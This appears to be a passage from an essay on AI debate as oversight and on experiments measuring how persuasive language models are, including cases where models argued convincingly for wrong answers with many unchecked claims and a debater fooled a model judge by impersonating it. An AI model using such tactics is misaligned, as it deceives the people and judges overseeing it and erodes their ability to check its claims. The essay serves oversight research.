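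All the tactics on these lists are familiar, but people and programs compiled the lists by reading transcripts, and a trick they did not recognise would look to them like a good argument. Maths problems partly solve this, because researchers know which verdicts were wrong. They could collect every case in which the judge accepted a false claim, remove those that a known trick explains, and study the rest. If many cases remained, that would suggest new tricks. Kenton and colleagues do not report such a count, and say that they do not fully understand which behaviours debate prevents.

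### More facts, delivered faster

The largest experiments measure persuasion without an opponent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while chatting with a partner, who was either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly told the partner whether to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money for success, and quiz takers for correct answers.

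Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 points when it argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%) and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one (45.7% against 35.4%). The larger lead on wrong answers is weak evidence of a special talent for deception, because humans already did so well on right answers that Claude had much less room to improve. Claude's odds of persuading a quiz taker were about 1.4 times a human's when it argued for the right answer and 1.5 times when it argued for the wrong one, so its advantage was nearly the same in both cases.

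The researchers' analysis of the texts suggests that Claude succeeded by expressing more conviction. Its influence faded as the quiz went on, while the human persuaders' influence did not. This supports the idea that judges learn from experience, though the learning required a persuader who was wrong half the time.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested which tactics persuade best. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. The researchers told the models which of eight strategies to use. Models told only to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and those told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Telling stories, reframing the issue in moral terms and other methods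 from the psychology of persuasion worked less well than facts and evidence, and some did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the message to the person added less than half a point.

The number of checkable claims explains much of the difference between strategies. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when its strategy was to give information, and fewer than 10 when it used other strategies. The claims did not have to be true, and methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

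The same team tried a mild form of training to win. They used 56,283 conversations to build a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, then had the persuader generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. With open-source models, this added 2.3 points of persuasion. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each accounts for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. This estimate is crude because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies, but it leaves most of the gain unexplained. If these results contain an unfamiliar tactic, the unexplained gain is a good place to look for it.

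The best of 12 replies is unlikely to be very unfamiliar, however, because it will almost always be one that the model would have produced fairly often anyway. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000, which was AlphaGo's prior for move 37, has about a 1 in 800 chance of being among the 12. Choosing among 12 samples is therefore much less likely to find something unusual than AlphaGo's search or self-play.

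*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison with human experts. It tested AI systems against several classes of human persuaders, including 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and were paid for eight hours of research. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems' lead over that group.

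| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Same debaters after coaching | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Of the debaters, 43 returned for coaching, in which they studied the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and look up what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but were not significantly more persuasive. None of the 275 individual persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

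The AI systems normally wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, which came to about 1,900 words over a whole conversation, against roughly 300 from a coached debater. In another condition, the researchers held the AI to replies of about 51 words that took about 92 seconds to arrive, to match the debaters. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of under two points either way. If the AI systems had relied on an unknown tactic, these limits should not have removed their advantage entirely.

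So most of the AI's advantage came from producing more material faster. A slowed-down AI that ties with world-class debaters is still impressive, since it didn't need weeks of preparation. The result can be explained without assuming that the AI used different tactics that worked equally well, though it may have. The debaters had also been able to read as many of its arguments as they liked.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested real donations, and the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for a children's charity. Earlier research had found much less advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled direct comparisons and found almost no difference between AI and human persuaders (0.02 standard deviations), although results varied widely between studies. The format may partly explain the contrast.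 Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. An AI's speed is also little help in a single message of fixed length.

These trials are limited as evidence about debate because nobody argued the other side and most of the questions were political opinions without a right answer. In a debate between two copies of one model, both can write equally fast, but a judge who hears 25 claims from each side cannot check them all. A length limit, which Irving and colleagues proposed for debate in 2018, removes the advantage that the trials measured, but it cannot remove a tactic that works in 50 words.

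### Imitating a gap that does not exist yet

Nobody can yet test judges against debaters that are superhuman at argument in general, so all these experiments imitate that situation, usually by hiding information from the judge or by using a weaker model as the judge.

Hiding information from a judge creates a different problem from the one people worry about with superhuman arguments. A judge who hasn't read the story can understand the decisive passage once a debater quotes it. The professionals who watched AlphaGo could see the whole board and still couldn't tell whether move 37 was good. When a judge lacks only information, debate can work simply because an opponent supplies it. That may be why results have been more mixed when judges and debaters have the same information.

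Using a weaker model as judge comes closer to the superhuman case, but the gap in ability has been small. Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two thirds of the maths problems by itself. The model it supervised began slightly below that and reached about three quarters during training. The researchers also point out that the two models had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between people and a superhuman AI might cause different kinds of failure. For example, pretending to be the judge worked well against a language model that received everything as one stream of text. A person who knows which debater wrote a passage is unlikely to fall for this, but people have other weaknesses, such as the apparent preference for the first speaker in the detective debates.

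*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* instead used debaters that scored higher than their judges on standard tests, and judges with no expertise in the topic. This covers more kinds of ability, including persuasion, but the paper acknowledges that it is a limited measure. A non-expert who reads a 600-word debate on mirror life is also in a different position from an expert who reads an argument that no human could have devised. The expert may be more likely to catch an error, or may be more confident in a wrong judgement, as Nunn was about Deep Blue's pawn moves.

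The little evidence on larger gaps in strength between an AI system and its supervisor is not encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four kinds of oversight game at different gaps. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in all four games declined as the gap widened.

Kenton and colleagues counter that each generation of models may judge the training of the next. The judge would then usually be a slightly weaker model of similar design, which is what they tested. People would have to judge superhuman debaters directly only if they wanted to check the chain of models themselves. But a tactic that fools every model in the chain would pass from one generation to the next without any person seeing it work.

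In chess, researchers don't need to simulate a gap in ability between AI and humans, because engines are far stronger than any human. Miller and colleagues' proposal could be carried out with a grandmaster as the player and an engine arguing each side. An ordinary engine could give the honest advice, but someone would have to build the dishonest one, which would look for bad moves a grandmaster would accept. The wins and losses would then show whether grandmasters can tell honest advice from dishonest, and how much hearing the engines argue helps them.
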